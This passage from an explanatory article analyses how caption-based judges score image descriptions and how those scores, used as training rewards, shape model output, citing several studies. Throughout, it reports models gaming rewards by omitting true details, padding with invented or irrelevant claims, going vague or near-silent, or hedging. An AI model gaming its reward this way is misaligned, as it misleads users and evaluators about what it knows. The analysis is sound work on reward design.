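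The method is unreliable. A threshold strict enough to catch 95% of the invented objects would also have flagged 72% of the real ones. The model was also checking its own output, so if it had mistaken a mailbox for a fire hydrant, it would probably make the same mistake during the check.

### Checking only what the caption leaves open

Checking every claim against the image abandons the text-only design and makes the caption nearly redundant for judging truth. As a compromise, the text-only judge can settle the claims that the caption supports or contradicts, and a model with the image can check only the unmentioned ones. In the earlier ten-claim example, this requires three image checks instead of ten.

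The cost savings may be smaller than this suggests. A developer can send all ten claims to the checking model in one request, and the image often makes up much of that request's cost. Nearly every long answer contains at least one claim the caption doesn't mention, so nearly all of them will need the image anyway.

A better reason is that every check can go wrong. Suppose the checking model accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. In the earlier hypothetical example of 100 claims about giraffes and 100 about collars, 160 claims are true. The captions support 84 of these and don't mention the other 76 or any of the 40 false claims.

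| Method | True claims rejected | False claims accepted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, strict for giraffes and lenient for collars | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Image check on all 200 claims | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Image check on the 116 unmentioned claims | 7.6 | 8 | 15.6 |

Checking every claim does no better here than the best text-only rule, because the checking model overturns about eight correct verdicts on claims the caption had already settled. Checking only the claims the caption doesn't mention avoids those errors.

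This calculation assumes that captions contain no mistakes. If the caption says that the rug is light blue when it is grey, a selective check never compares the rug's colour with the image. It passes an answer that repeats the mistake and fails one that corrects it. With this checking model, testing the supported claims as well would reduce errors only if more than one in nine of them were false. A careful human caption should have a lower error rate than that, but a weak model's caption may not. If the same model writes the caption and checks the claims, it may make the same mistake twice, and then checking everything helps less than the calculation implies.

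Labels of "contradicted" deserve more suspicion, because the text-only judge may have applied them wrongly. GPT-4 labelled a wine glass as conflicting with descriptions that merely omitted it, and a check restricted to "unmentioned" claims would have missed that error. With the same checking model, testing contradicted claims is worthwhile if more than about 18% of them are true. A developer can estimate that share by comparing a sample of them with the images, and can do the same for supported claims before deciding to leave them unchecked.

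## What a model learns when these scores are its reward

A bad scoring rule misranks models on a benchmark. When a developer uses the same scores as a training reward, the rule also changes what the model writes. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers about an image, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. If answers that leave out the puppies' breed keep scoring higher, the model will gradually stop naming breeds. Caption-based scores have already shaped LLaVA-Hound in a similar way, because ChatGPT's ratings determined which answers it was trained to favor.

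### When it pays to add a detail

Suppose a model could add one more claim to its answer. Let p be the chance that the claim is true, r the mention rate for details of that kind, and c the chance that the caption contradicts the claim if it is false. Assume again that the caption has no mistakes and that the judge compares correctly.

Under a strict reward, a supported claim earns +1 and any other claim −1. The caption supports the claim with probability pr, so the expected reward is

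pr − (1 − pr) = 2pr − 1.

Under a lenient reward, a claim earns −1 only if the caption contradicts it, which happens with probability (1 − p)c, and +1 otherwise. The expected reward is

1 − 2(1 − p)c.

A judge with access to the truth would give an average score of 2p − 1. The table compares the three for a detail like a breed, assuming one caption in ten names it, so r and c are both 0.1.

| Chance that the claim is true | Judge that knows the truth | Strict reward | Lenient reward |
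|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +1 | −0.8 | +1 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| 0% | −1 | −1 | +0.8 |

The strict reward trains models to leave details out, because a model loses 0.8 points for naming a breed it is certain of. If r is below one half, a detail isn't worth mentioning under this reward even when the model is certain of it. Under the lenient reward, a model gains 0.8 points for naming a breed that is certainly wrong, so it learns to pad. Every claim is worth adding under this reward if c is below one half.

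Neither rule rewards accuracy much. Going from certainly wrong to certainly right is worth 2 points with a judge that has the correct answers, but only 2r under strict scoring and 2c under lenient scoring. For breeds, both are 0.2. For collars, c is close to zero, so a lenient reward hardly depends on whether the collar exists.

A developer could instead give unmentioned claims 0 points, which makes the expected reward pr − (1 − p)c. For breeds, where r and c are equal, this is r(2p − 1), a tenth of the true reward. Naming a breed then raises the expected reward only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. For collars, the expected reward is about pr, which is never negative, so the model loses no reward by inventing a collar.

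Many rewards are the share of claims that pass rather than a sum of points. With such a reward, adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of passing is higher than the share of the answer's existing claims that pass. This is why padding raised the ten-claim answer's lenient score and lowered its strict one.

### Training runs that come close to a direct test

A direct test would train the same model twice, changing only how the reward treats unmentioned claims. No published experiment seems to have done this with image captions. The nearest equivalent, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), uses only text. It trained the language model Qwen3-8B on factual requests, with web documents in place of a caption. One of its rewards, VeriScore, is the share of an answer's claims that the documents support. A variant rewards the share that the documents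 don't contradict, which makes the reward lenient toward unmentioned claims instead of strict.

The strict reward cut the share of incorrect claims in long answers from 61.9% to 40.6%, but the model drifted towards vague, trivially true statements. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 54.7% to 42.2%. Under the lenient variant, the model added correct but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval result also got worse. The vagueness and the padding fit the derivation imperfectly, because Chen and colleagues report that the strict reward encouraged irrelevant true statements too. The padding also differed from the false details that are the concern with captions. Web documents probably contradict a wrong date or birthplace far more often than a caption contradicts an invented detail such as a collar, so true statements would be the safer padding when answers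 are checked against web documents.

The reward that Chen and colleagues recommend doesn't penalise claims the documents don't mention, yet it doesn't lead to padding. An answer gets 1 if nothing in it contradicts the documents and 0 otherwise. Biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. An extra claim adds no reward under this rule and multiplies the chance of a full reward by 1 − (1 − p)c, which can only lower it. A model can exploit the rule by writing almost nothing, and this one did when the researchers weakened the penalty for departing from its original behaviour. With captions, the rule would do little to discourage claims about collars, because that factor is almost exactly 1 when captions never deny them.

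*SC-Captioner* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the closest case among caption-trained models. The model describes an image and then revises its description. The reward compares both versions with a reference caption, using a parser to extract objects, attributes and relations from each text. The model earns points for adding things that the reference contains and for removing things that the reference lacks. It loses points for adding objects or attributes that the reference lacks and for removing ones that the reference contains. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this can penalize a true detail missing from the reference, but they found this uncommon when references were fairly complete. Their references were GPT-4o descriptions that people corrected until each covered at least 80% of the objects in its image.

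Without the punishments, object precision fell from 80.2% to 77.5% and recall rose from 66.0% to 67.6%. The fall in precision probably reflects real errors, because precision was measured against a longer list of objects than the reference contained. The derivation predicts both changes, but the comparison is confounded because the punishments also covered the removal of correct details, and even without them the model still earned points for deleting whatever the reference lacked. Recall counts only what is in the reference caption, so it doesn't measure whether the model also began to report more true details beyond it.

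*Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) warns that a model can exploit an unbalanced reward by naming fewer objects, which raises its precision. In *BalCapRL* (2026), using weaker reference captions for the recall reward gave slightly worse results than dropping that reward.

Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues found a much larger effect from ignoring additions in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026). They trained a customer-support agent using human operators' replies as references. One reward measured only how much of the verified content of an operator's reply the agent covered, so unsupported additions did not lower it. Another measured only the share of the agent's claims that were supported by the evidence it had retrieved.

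| Reward | Text answers with a hallucination | Outcomes that addressed the customer's need |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage only | 76.7% | 86.8% |
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% |
| Both combined | 32.5% | 68.3% |

A hallucination here includes any unsupported assertion. This strict definition is easier to defend than it would be with captions, because the reward compares the agent's claims with the same evidence the agent had.

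### Captions inside the reward model

In 2023, Sun and colleagues used captions to help a reward model detect hallucinations in answers about images. They trained the reward model on 10,000 human preferences between such answers. When it received only the image, it sometimes missed hallucinations, and the model trained on its scores learned to write longer answers rather than more accurate ones. In their method, Fact-RLHF, the reward model also received five human captions of the image, or written explanations for some questions, to help it catch claims that this text didn't support. It had no written rule for details the captions didn't mention and had to learn from the preferences how to use the captions.

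On MMHal-Bench, Sun and colleagues' 7B model scored 1.8 out of 6 before reinforcement learning, 1.8 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 2.1 after Fact-RLHF. The captions may not account for all of the improvement, since Fact-RLHF also penalised long answers and, where a question had a known answer, wrong ones. The benchmark scores are also doubtful evidence because the benchmark's prompt encourages a closed-world reading. A model that stayed close to what captions mention could score higher without inventing any less. Sun and colleagues also warn that short or evasive answers can score well.

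CAREVL gives captions more influence. Its five text-only reward models vote on pairs of answers, and Dai and colleagues used about 15,000 of the pairs excluded from the first stage of training in a second stage. If the vote was three to two, GPT-4o's label stands. If at least four of the reward models disagree with it, their label replaces it, although GPT-4o was given the image and they were given only a caption by another model, Qwen2-VL-72B. The reward model being trained then writes about ten judgements of each pair, and a language model scores them, again using the caption. Training favours the highest-scoring judgement that agrees with the label over all the others.

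A closed-world reading could enter the training data at this point. Suppose GPT-4o prefers an answer because it correctly mentions the red collar, but the caption omits the collar and four of the five voters treat it as invented. The label flips, and the new reward model learns to reject GPT-4o's correct judgement. Requiring four votes out of five protects against mistakes the voters make independently, but all five read the same caption, and three are Skywork models, including two versions of the same model. If the voters instead tended to favour rich detail, the same step could teach the reward model to prefer invented details.

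This is an inference from the design, since Dai and colleagues don't report how many labels changed or how often the new label was wrong. The second stage as a whole raised accuracy on the hallucination questions in VL-RewardBench from 49.8% to 66.3%, so any harm from the flipped labels was smaller than the stage's other benefits. Accuracy on reasoning questions rose only from 55.0% to 56.3%. The researchers suspect that short captions gave the voters too little to reason about, which left few reliable reasoning examples for the first stage.

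### Letting the image settle the differences

*ClaimDiff-RL* uses the reference caption only to suggest what to check. The judge receives the image, the model's caption and a reference caption, and lists the differences between the two captions. For each difference, it checks the image to decide whether the model is right, the reference is right, both are right or both are wrong. It then records each caption's errors, including omissions, and weights them 1, 1.25 or 1.6 by severity.

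The simpler of its two rewards counts only the model's own errors. If the judge finds D differences and the model's errors have a total weight of E, the reward is

R = 1 − E / (1.6 × D).

Suppose the reference caption mentions four puppies on a light blue rug. The model writes that there are four labradoodle puppies, that one wears a red collar and that a cat sits behind them. It has added the breed, the collar and the cat, and omitted the rug. If the judge gives the invented cat a weight of 1.6 and the omission of the rug 1.25, the reward is 1 − 2.85/6.4, or about 0.55. Leaving out the true collar would lower the reward to 0.41 and leaving out the invented cat would raise it to 0.74, whereas a reward based on the reference caption alone couldn't do both.

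The second reward, called relative, subtracts the reference's errors from the model's:

R = 1/2 − (E − E_ref) / (3.2 × D).

A true detail that the reference missed then counts against the reference, which gives the model another incentive to include it. Both formulas give a neutral reward to captions with no differences from the reference, so that a short caption can't get the maximum reward by leaving the judge nothing to dispute.

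To test the trained models, the researchers used 160 images with human-written captions. The judge again looked for differences and checked the model's side against the image, with these verdicts:

| Difference | Image supports the model's claim | Image contradicts it | Image can't settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model contradicts the reference | no hallucination | hallucination | no hallucination |
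| The model adds information | no hallucination | hallucination | no hallucination |
| The model leaves out a fact | omission | omission | omission |

The last column doesn't count a claim as an error if the image can't show whether it's true, so the test probably understates how often the models assert things they couldn't have seen.

The experiment compared the two claim-level rewards with a single score from 0 to 10 for the whole caption, which the judge gave with or without a reference. All runs used the same starting model, images and training method. Models trained on whole-caption scores quickly came to hallucinate less, but they left out more facts and wrote much shorter captions, especially when the judge had no reference. Models trained on the claim-level rewards wrote longer captions and left out fewer facts. The pattern was similar on Capability, a separate captioning benchmark.

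| Reward | Average F1 | F1 for counting objects |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 69.5 | 44.1 |
| Whole caption, with a reference | 67.9 | 37.0 |
| Whole caption, no reference | 65.8 | 31.1 |
| Claim-level, model's errors only | 69.3 | 45.6 |
| Claim-level, relative | 71.5 | 49.8 |

Claim-level rewards let a developer adjust the balance between saying more and inventing less, but they don't remove the conflict between the two. With equal weights for all errors, a model trained on the relative reward averaged 2.18 hallucinations and 0.49 omissions per image. The standard weights gave 1.60 and 0.76, and steeper weights gave 1.32 and 0.92.

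Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the references and the captions for the initial fine-tuning, and it was the judge in both training and the 160-image test, so some of the gains on that test may reflect its preferences. However, three human experts agreed with 87% of about 300 of its labels. The judge also depends on the reference more than the design suggests. When it assessed the same captions without a reference, it found 0.97 hallucinations per image instead of 1.52. A detail that the reference omits may therefore go unchecked even though the judge has the image.

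### The penalty for hedging

A model can also avoid errors by being vague. The judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* treats "possibly red" or "red or orange" as an error when the image clearly shows the colour. A separate rule counts phrases such as "might be", "appears" and "hard to tell", allows one for every 90 words, and multiplies the reward by

exp(−0.1 × number of phrases over the limit).

Five hedging phrases over the limit reduce the reward by about 39%. With the penalty, hedging phrases fell from 1.75% to 0.89% of the word count, while hallucinations and omissions hardly changed. But the rule counts hedging phrases whether or not the doubt is justified, so saying that a puppy's mouth can't be seen counts toward the limit as much as hedging needlessly about the rug.

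### What carries over to text-only judges

All the judges in this experiment saw the image, including those that scored whole captions. Even when the prompt included a reference and told the judge not to penalise correct details missing from it, the captions got shorter. So if a model trained on caption-based scores becomes terse, a single score that penalises invented details more than omitted ones may be enough to explain it, without the judge treating unmentioned details as false.

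The experiment gives no reason to expect the same balance from a text-only judge that scores claim by claim. Such a judge could still penalise the missing rug, because it needs only the reference to notice the omission, but it couldn't distinguish the collar from the cat.
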